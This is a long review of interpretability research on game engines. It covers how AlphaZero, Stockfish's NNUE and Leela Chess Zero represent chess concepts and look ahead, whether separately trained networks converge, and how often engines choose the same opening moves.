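Because so many of the labels come from Stockfish 8, the study also compares two engines. AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 had no training data or training method in common, so shared training can't explain the overlap. The game itself can, because material, mobility and king safety all help predict who will win, which makes them useful both to a programmer writing an engine and to a network learning to play.

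Stockfish's programmers took king safety from human chess theory, so the study compares AlphaZero with that theory, not with a second machine that discovered the concept independently. The comparison also runs in only one direction. A high score means that AlphaZero's activations contain what Stockfish's formulas compute, and the score would be just as high if they also contained much more.

Lopsided positions may also inflate the r² of 0.75, because material alone predicts much of Stockfish's total score in them. McGrath and colleagues did not calculate a separate r² for balanced positions, so the figure probably overstates how closely the two evaluations agree when a position is hard to judge.

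McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, for instance halfway through an exchange of queens. The two engines' evaluations may differ here because the engines search differently. Stockfish's search plays out such captures before applying its formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

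### Hex and Go

A probe can find a concept that an engine never uses. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore probed an AlphaZero-style engine for the board game Hex and also tested its behaviour. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and the other from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and there are no draws.

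The study used nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces are separated by two empty cells, either of which would join them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Another pattern is the dead cell, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills it.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern, and others had its pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserved all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They measured how much better the probes did on the real boards than on the rearranged ones. This control is more demanding than the random labels McGrath and colleagues used, which no probe could learn.

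The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On a typical board, the opponent breaks into a bridge and the engine loses unless it completes the connection. The engine passed the dead-cell tests if it did not waste a move on a dead cell. By the end of training, the engine could use all the connecting patterns to win, and the probes detected them well above the control. The engine began to pass the tests with search before its policy could pass them alone, as expected from self-play.

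Lovering and colleagues point out that an engine could pass many of these tests by following a single general rule, "stop the chain that is about to win", without distinguishing a bridge from any other pattern. However, the pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which one rule would not obviously produce. The study also did not check whether the engine misplays the same boards on which its network fails to register the pattern.

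According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Tomlin and colleagues extracted keywords from move-by-move Go commentary and probed a network for them, along with simpler concepts defined by patterns of stones. The keywords were easier to detect in the later layers, and the patterns in the earlier ones. Taking concepts from commentary avoids having to define them by formula, but the labels are noisy because commentators mention only some of what is on the board. A low score therefore would not show that the network lacks a concept.

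The order in which concepts appear across a network's layers carries over only partly from game to game. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that could win at once were easiest to detect in the final layers, while those that would matter only later were easiest to detect in the middle layers. In AlphaZero's chess network, mate threats also became easier to detect toward the final layers, but several other concepts became harder to detect.

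### Do the concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that fading is the general rule. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. Ruoss and colleagues had trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, so any human concepts in it may have come from Stockfish. Studying it can still show how a different architecture stores those concepts.

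Lomasov and colleagues chose six strategic themes, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. In the early layers, their best probes identified a theme with up to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, most accuracies were between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers, which determine the move, drift toward "alien representations".

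The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It did not include the same probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, so some of the probes' success in early layers may come from the board itself, which is still easy to recover in layer 2. Two of the three probing methods also used only the activations at the point in the sequence where the network evaluates its chosen move. In deep layers, those activations may contain little besides that evaluation. The third method used the whole sequence, and its performance also declined in deeper layers, but it was weaker than the other two throughout.

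*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used the same test suite on AlphaZero. It found vectors in the network's last layers that separated positions with a theme from positions without it about 90 to 92 per cent of the time. The two studies used different networks and somewhat different methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the AlphaZero results also suggest that human themes need not disappear as a network approaches its decision.

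Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in random order, so that memorised openings are useless. Players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions, 40 for each theme. The table gives the best method's accuracy on each kind of position, using probes fitted on standard chess.

| Theme | Standard chess, % | Chess960, % |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
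| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |

The losses in the table range from about 4 to 11 points. Across all three methods the range is 1.5 to 12, which is less than the "10–20%" that Lomasov and colleagues give in their text. They see the losses as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of grasping principles. But the probes had not been fitted on Chess960 positions either, and a probe can fail on unfamiliar positions even if the network represents the theme well. Fitting the probes on Chess960 would help to separate these explanations. When the researchers tried this, accuracy fell further for several themes, but they had only 240 positions for both fitting and testing. The best method was more than 70 per cent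 accurate on every theme in Chess960, which suggests that the probes detect more than memorised openings.

### Readable and used

In Pálsson and Björnsson's retraining experiments, the accuracy of a linear probe was only a moderate guide to how much a concept mattered for Stockfish's play. Imbalance may be a similar case in AlphaZero. Probes could detect it in the early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value. A study that checked only for presence would count imbalance as a concept AlphaZero shares with Stockfish, although it seems to play little direct part in AlphaZero's evaluation.

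A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the moves change. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero. They took a vector that stood for a theme in the Strategic Test Suite, added a little of it to the activations, and had the network solve puzzles on that theme. It chose the right move more often, and the gain was larger for vectors that had identified their theme more accurately. So for these themes, the information that could be read from the activations also affected which moves the network chose.

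Such interventions are hard to do precisely. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work in which researchers tried to erase a concept by removing whatever a probe had detected. Some of the concept survived, and in some cases the removal destroyed other information that the network needed.

Researchers have since looked for concepts in Leela Chess Zero without choosing them in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders and similar methods to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one thing. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies this approach to Leela's network together with its search, to look for features that distinguish one plan from another.

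In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down every layer of Leela's transformer BT4 in this way. They then described some features in chess terms and checked the descriptions with a program. One feature appeared to mark enemy pieces that a pawn could capture. The description was correct in 97 per cent of cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 87 per cent of cases that fitted the description. The corresponding figures were 67 and 10 per cent for another feature, which seemed to mark squares where the enemy queen threatened mate in one.

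Leela may detect most such threats even when the figure is as low as 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues think their descriptions are sometimes broader than the features, because the method has split one human concept among several features. If so, two engines could both have all the information in "mate threat" but divide it differently among their features. Lin and colleagues present a selection of interpretable features, so their results do not show what share of the network's features a chess player would recognise. But when three players rated samples for consistency from 1 to 5, one kind of feature averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons.

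The researchers could also switch a feature off and measure the effect on each move's probability. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4's policy gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the queen move to features that carried information about the bishop supporting it and the rook defending against it. They attributed the network's failure to rank it first to features that overweighted defensive duties connected with White's g2 pawn. If they are right, concepts that a player would recognise were involved in both the good move and the mistake. A search would soon correct this mistake, since the policy already gives the mating move a substantial probability.

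### Concepts that people did not have

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that nobody has named, which probes cannot find. The final version of this work is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Since both versions were strong, the differences between them are likely to be things AlphaZero learned late.

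In each position they ran the search and compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one. If z⁺ stands for the activations at a step of the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of the worse line, they looked for a vector v with

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the absolute values of v's entries as small in total as possible. Such a vector stands for something that is more present all along the good plan than along the bad one. They reversed the inequality to find things that a good plan avoids.

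This produced many vectors, most of them useless or already familiar. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that fitted a vector, then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on positions from one concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

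The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector better than those from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. A concept could therefore pass as novel either because people have never thought of it or because they know it but seldom reach positions where it applies.

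Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was just below 2700. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
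|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent. The results by concept are less clear, with scores rising on eight, falling on two and staying the same on three. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, two losses and three ties, all in whole puzzles, should give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3.

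The experiment also lacked a control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned something more general, such as that the answer is often a quiet and surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The scoring worked against the grandmasters, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure. The results are encouraging evidence that top players can learn something from these positions, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors stand for.

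In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, without any immediate win. Schut and colleagues say that each idea is familiar to strong players, but they consider the combination new. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, then solved two of four new ones.

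Concepts like this would test convergence better than king safety does, because no programmer could have written them into Stockfish. But Schut and colleagues extracted them only from AlphaZero, and the student networks they taught were earlier versions of the same program. Looking for the same concepts in Leela's network, which learned from different games, would be a stronger test.

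## Do Stockfish and neural engines represent a position in the same way?

Stockfish and neural engines seem to represent a position in only partly the same way. Stockfish's NNUE network and the much larger network of Leela Chess Zero probably share basic concepts such as material. But Leela's network also appears to compute some tactical sequences before any search begins, and Stockfish's has little capacity for that. The evidence comes from separate studies of each engine, because nobody seems to have compared their activations directly.

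### What NNUE can compute

Each of NNUE's input lists has 41,024 entries, and 40,960 of them (64 × 10 × 64) combine a king's square with the type, owner and square of another piece. According to cp4space, the other 64 do nothing and are apparently left over from shogi.

Because every entry includes a king's square, the network can learn that a white knight on g5 matters more when Black's king is on g8 than when it is on c8. Otherwise, the first layer can only add up one weight per piece for each of its 256 numbers, and the knight's weight is the same wherever the other pieces stand. Pieces first interact when the network clamps each sum to the range from 0 to 127. Suppose, with invented weights, that one sum starts at −10, a knight on g5 adds 6 and a queen on h5 adds 7. Either piece alone leaves the sum below zero, so the clamp turns it into 0, but the two together bring it to 3. A positive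 value here would mean that both attackers are close to the king. The next two layers can combine such values, but with only 32 units each they can hardly work through a sequence of moves.

Stockfish can use such a simple network because its search plays the moves out. The search determines who wins a piece, and the network evaluates the resulting position. A tactic that lasts three half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), with about 30 legal moves at each turn, requires looking at about 27,000 positions. At the speeds cp4space gives, Stockfish could score them all in about half a millisecond, even without the savings from alpha-beta, while Leela would need about two-thirds of a second.

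### How NNUE differs from the formula it replaced

Stockfish 14.1 contained both a network and the older handwritten formula, so the two could be run on the same positions. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both on 100,000 positions from a Leela dataset, without search. The network used one of eight sets of small layers, depending on the number of pieces on the board. It also had a shortcut that carried a value for each piece and square straight to the output.

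The two evaluations give the pieces nearly the same values, close to the textbook values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, though the network's are slightly lower. In both, the other pieces become less valuable relative to pawns as the game goes on. Other things being equal, the network also scores a side higher for having a pair of bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, and for facing doubled pawns, which matches the advice in chess books.

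Beyond these basics, the two evaluations have less in common. The handwritten formula adds up 13 concepts, and Pálsson and Björnsson tried to predict the network's score from the same 13. They measured each concept's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average rise in the prediction's r² when that concept is added to many different selections of the others. The table gives the results for the eight best-known concepts. "Winnable" is Stockfish's name for a correction that mainly reduces the score in endings that are hard to win, such as those with bishops on opposite colours.

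| Concept | Contribution to the handwritten score | Contribution to the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Only Winnable and passed pawns count for more in the network than in the formula. King safety counts for less than a quarter as much.

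Pálsson and Björnsson report that the 13 concepts together explain less than half of the variation in the network's score. Their own table conflicts with this, because Shapley values of this kind should add up to the r² of the full prediction, and the network's 13 values add up to 0.75. Whichever figure is right, the prediction leaves out a good part of the network's evaluation. That part doesn't have to come from new concepts, because the prediction gives each concept one fixed weight, while the network can give passed pawns more weight in an endgame than in an opening.

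Pálsson and Björnsson also probed the network before and after its first layer. Every probe was more accurate after the layer, so the layer had computed something relevant to each concept. Accuracy more than quadrupled for Winnable but hardly changed for space. Probes for king safety and threats did poorly in most phases of the game. The researchers did not probe the later layers, where the information is more compressed and takes a different route depending on the number of pieces.

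They then looked at positions where the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides. The network seemed better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns that would soon promote, even when the threat was several moves away. The handwritten formula often exaggerated the danger to a king that a rook or queen could attack immediately. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network does understand king safety but has learned its own, more effective way to judge it.

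This is plausible, but they do not identify the network's method, and they judged the positions by eye. Their later experiments also showed that a linear probe can miss information in a network this compressed. The network's training may explain why it can recognize threats. Stockfish's developers fitted the first NNUE networks to scores from deep searches, so a network could learn, without calculating the moves, that a certain pattern usually loses a queen a few moves later.

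McGrath and colleagues had noticed a similar ability to recognize tactics in AlphaZero and suggested that it came from learning a policy and a value together. Stockfish's network has no policy, and Pálsson and Björnsson take this as proof that a network can learn such tactics without one. However, Stockfish 14.1 dates from 2021, when its developers began to use Leela's data, so some of the network's tactical knowledge may come from an engine that has a policy.

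AlphaZero's value output came to depend noticeably on king safety. McGrath and colleagues measured this using the king-safety formula from Stockfish 8 and positions from human games, while Pálsson and Björnsson used the formula from Stockfish 14.1 and positions from Leela's dataset. Because of these differences, the two studies cannot show whether AlphaZero and Stockfish's network evaluate king safety differently.

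### One sacrifice in two engines

Leela's network can do much more calculation than Stockfish's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies T82, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. T82 keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in every layer carry information between squares. At the end, the policy scores each move from the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

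The networks differ more in computation per position than in number of parameters. NNUE has 10.5 million weights in its first layer, but it uses only those that match the pieces on the board. With 30 pieces besides the kings, it uses 2 × 30 × 256, or about 15,000, of these weights, plus the 17,500 in the later layers. Leela's network uses nearly all its weights for every position, and many of them once for each square.

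In one puzzle from the study, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

Stockfish can solve this without help from its network. The search tries the knight move and then the capture, which leaves White a knight down. The network would presumably give White a poor score here, but the search goes on to White's next moves. When it tries the rook move, it finds that Black is in check and has no legal reply. This is checkmate by the rules, so the search needs no estimate. It then passes the result back up the line. Since the rook move wins and Black had no alternative to the capture, the knight move wins too, regardless of the network's score for the position after the capture.

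Leela's network ranks the knight move first after evaluating the starting position once. It might do so because the sacrifice resembles others from its training, or because it represents the rook move that comes next. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made one small change to the position, chosen to alter Leela's top move while hardly affecting a weaker network. In this puzzle the change was on h6. They ran Leela's network on both versions and recorded the activations. Then they reran it on the original, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the knight move dropped, that square held information the network used to choose the move.

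In an early layer, the most important square was h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land two half-moves later, and in the late layers it was g6, the knight's destination. So the network seems to have computed the rook's move to h4 first and then used the result to choose the knight move.

The same pattern held on average over about 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third half-move would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the 61 squares not involved in the change, the first half-move or the third, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

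### How far Leela's network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues found one attention head, L12H12, that carries information back from the later move to the earlier one. A single number controls how much it transfers from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. When they set this number to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

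Other heads follow the way a piece moves. The researchers counted 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, a rook head could help the network compute what the rook would attack from h4. To test this, they took puzzles longer than three half-moves and blocked information from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would stand there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces made little difference.

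They also trained a probe to predict where the third half-move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a network of the same design with random weights. This result and the interventions are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these positions and uses what it finds.

The positions are far from typical, however. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first half-move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The study does not show how much the network looks ahead in a quiet position.

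Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the same network represents moves further ahead. Probes could still detect the fifth half-move. They detected the seventh only faintly, though better than in a random network. The mechanism also depended on the kind of tactic. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and when the line ended in checkmate, while head L12H17 mattered more in longer lines without a checkmate. This looks more like a collection of specialised shortcuts than a general search procedure, although some of the shortcuts seem to work the same way at different numbers of moves ahead.

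A search also has to compare alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network does this. Cruz took 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the square of one line's third half-move, the probability of the other line's first move often rose. The network therefore seems to consider both continuations when it chooses, but Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

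The network may not choose the right move even when one of its intermediate layers prefers it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move T82 would choose if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament between these partial networks, the one that stopped after layer 11 was rated 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network. The last few layers therefore greatly improve the choice of move, but they also overturn some correct choices. The researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move and the final output did not. About 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead.

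The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. A probe could predict the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. In 97 per cent of the unsolved puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move its policy chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they used formulas from Stockfish 8 to find a direction in the activations that made the policy give less weight to the opponent's threats. Pushing layer 13 in that direction recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. However, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves,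 so part of the gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive overall rather than from restoring answers it had already found.

Search solves this problem too. With the settings used for self-play, Leela's search gave the winning move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits in the forgotten puzzles. Like Stockfish, Leela needs search to correct its network's tactical mistakes, but its network has often worked out part of the tactics already.

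All three studies examined T82, though Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks. A stronger test of convergence would look for the same mechanism in the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength and may also have learned to look ahead, but they did not examine it. If it did learn to look ahead, the cause could hardly be Leela's self-play games. The same experiments would be harder to run on NNUE, because its first layer mixes all the squares and leaves no separate activations for h4 or g6.

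Look-ahead found in one Leela network may not extend to a network of another design either. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether linear probes on a convolutional Leela network could distinguish positions on the search's preferred line from positions on worse lines. The best probe had a precision of 58 per cent and a recall of 57 per cent, only slightly better than guessing if the two kinds of position were equally common. Jenner and colleagues tested a different task, so these low scores do not prove that convolutional networks lack look-ahead.

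### Direct comparisons of activations

So far, the comparison between engines has depended on concepts and mechanisms that researchers chose to look for. CKA does not require this choice. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match corresponding layers of image networks trained from different random weights, and even of networks with different architectures.

The nearest equivalent in a board game uses much weaker players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, on Othello games written as lists of moves. The models learned to predict the next move and never saw a board. For seven pairs of models, the researchers took the activations of the final layer at each step of the same games. They fitted a linear mapping W that made

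‖WF₁ − F₂‖

as small as possible, where F₁ and F₂ are the two models' activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's own. It would be 100 per cent if the two pointed in exactly the same direction.

The scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the pair, the type of games and the fitting method. One of those methods fitted the mapping without information about which steps corresponded. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models share an understanding of the game despite their different architectures.

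That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The comparison used models trained from scratch on only 20,000 games. The paired models still made illegal predictions 15 to 18 per cent of the time when trained on real games, and 27 to 38 per cent when trained on artificial ones. They had also learned from the same games, so shared data could explain much of the similarity. The results include no untrained models for comparison, which matters because a fitted mapping can produce high scores if all the activations point in roughly the same direction. At most, the models converged on a way of keeping track of the board. Their training didn't push them towards good play, because the task was to continue a game whether or not the move was good.

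No comparable study of superhuman engines seems to exist. McGrath and colleagues compared two training runs of AlphaZero, but only by probing for concepts they had chosen. AlphaZero and Leela would be a good pair for a direct comparison in chess because they learned from separate games, and one of Stockfish's 2020 networks would be a useful third. Researchers would also need untrained copies of each network as a baseline.

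### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a general theory that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts a high score in such a test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that images, texts and other data are all projections of one underlying reality. As networks grow and improve, they should represent that reality in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different architectures, tasks and kinds of data.

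The main evidence came from comparing image networks with language networks. Besides CKA, Huh and colleagues used a measure based on close neighbors. For each example, one finds the k examples that each network treats as most similar to it, and then calculates

neighbor agreement = number of neighbors in common / k

averaged over all the examples. For unrelated networks and n examples the expected score is k / (n − 1). With 10 neighbors and 1,024 examples, that is about 1 per cent, however wide the networks are. CKA has no such fixed baseline.

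This difference matters in the corrected comparison by Gröger and colleagues, which covered 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbor agreement and ability stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks come to agree on which examples are close to each other but not on how far apart the examples are.

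Others doubt that the remaining similarity has much to do with reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that their average CKA fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after. By this measure, training made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. That similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. These results are CKA scores, so they do not contradict the finding about neighbors.

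A philosophical objection also comes from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which argues that similar activation patterns do not establish what the patterns represent, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine how networks use them in a task. Chess is well suited to this kind of study. For example, Jenner and colleagues linked activations on h4 to a particular rook move by showing that changing the activations changed the network's choice.

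Games have played little part in the debate. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied images and language, and have hardly explored networks that represent how actions change a situation. Yet a board game looks like a favorable case for the hypothesis, because every engine plays by the same rules and each position has one correct result under perfect play, which the engine's evaluation estimates.

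Existing results give the hypothesis some indirect support. AlphaZero and Stockfish's network both arrived at roughly the textbook piece values, and AlphaZero did so without any data from people or other engines. But two networks can agree on piece values without representing positions in the same way. They may also need different information because they are used with different search methods. Leela's policy has to guide its search toward the right sacrifice, whereas Stockfish's search will usually reach the move without that guidance.

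A large difference between the two networks would not refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns networks as they grow and improve, and the Stockfish developers keep theirs small on purpose. Comparing AlphaZero and Leela at increasing sizes would be a fairer test. If the hypothesis is right, their neighbor agreement should rise with playing strength, and by more than it does for untrained networks of the same sizes.

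## Do separately trained engines choose the same moves?

Strong engines often choose the same moves, but strong play doesn't require it. Perfect players must agree on the result of a position, but they can choose any move that preserves it. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White has four legal moves, all with the king. Moving to d6 or f6 wins, because the king can then escort the pawn to the last rank. Moving back to d5 or f5 only draws, because Black's king can hold the squares in front of the pawn. Two perfect engines would never move back, but one might always choose d6 and the other f6, making their match rate in this position zero.

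If one engine plays move i with probability pᵢ and the other independently plays it with probability qᵢ, then

chance of a match = Σ pᵢqᵢ

which is one half if both engines choose between d6 and f6 at random.

Openings probably offer similar freedom. According to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, four first moves appear to be optimal on the 9x9 Go board, and under one set of rules each leaves Black 7 points ahead before komi. In chess, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) used AlphaZero's policy to estimate that the number of playable openings of 20 half-moves is roughly the square root of the number of legal ones. With 25 legal moves per turn, that would be equivalent to about five playable moves per turn.

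Engines can agree on the value of a position without agreeing on a move. In 2025, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish played 100 fast games from the normal starting position. *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025) reports that 99 were draws and Stockfish lost the other on time.

### One program, four training runs

McGrath and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of how much chance affects the choice of move. They compared four training runs of DeepMind's AlphaZero that differed only in their random seed. They looked at the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening in which White's third move brings a bishop to b5. Black can reply with the Berlin Defence, which develops a knight to f6, or push a pawn to a6 to challenge the bishop. The table shows the probability the policy gave each of three replies after a million training steps.

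| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If each network drew its move at random from its policy, runs 2 and 3 would match about 83 per cent of the time, and runs 1 and 2 only about 7 per cent. McGrath and colleagues were not surprised by the split, since there is no major difference between the two main replies in chess theory. All four networks gave the bishop move almost no probability, so they agreed much more closely on which moves were plausible than on which one to play.

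Such a split may last because of how the search formula allocates visits. If two moves have the same average value, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. Training on those visits then leaves the policy roughly unchanged, so nothing corrects a preference that arose by chance. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the way AlphaZero learns.

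For White's first move, they measured how widely each policy spread its probability, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A policy with an entropy of H bits is as spread out as an even choice among 2ᴴ moves. An untrained network gives all 20 first moves equal probability, so its entropy is 4.32 bits. In three of the trained networks, the entropy fell to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves.

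Human play developed in the opposite direction. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The early figure is based on only 135 games. AlphaZero's figures are also somewhat inflated because its policy learned from games with deliberately added randomness, so comparing the direction of change is more reliable than comparing the entropy values themselves.

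Despite these different paths, AlphaZero arrived at many of the openings people play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played it frequently during training. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero adopted the main first moves quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Some runs also came to favour the Berlin Defence soon after learning the basics, though human players had long considered it slightly worse than the pawn move 3...a6.

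### Openings in Go

The best-known opening idea shared by Go engines is the early 3-3 invasion. When the opponent has a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge, a player can invade at the 3-3 point diagonally behind it. The invader takes the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals used to consider this a bad trade early in the game. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned to play 3-3 sequences without training on human games, and Plaat notes that it switched to a better sequence after ten more hours of training.

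Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo also became known for the early invasion, and professionals adopted it. ELF OpenGo and KataGo, which trained on separate games, are the best evidence that engines discovered it independently. Players noticed the resemblance, but nobody seems to have counted how often each engine invades in the same set of positions.

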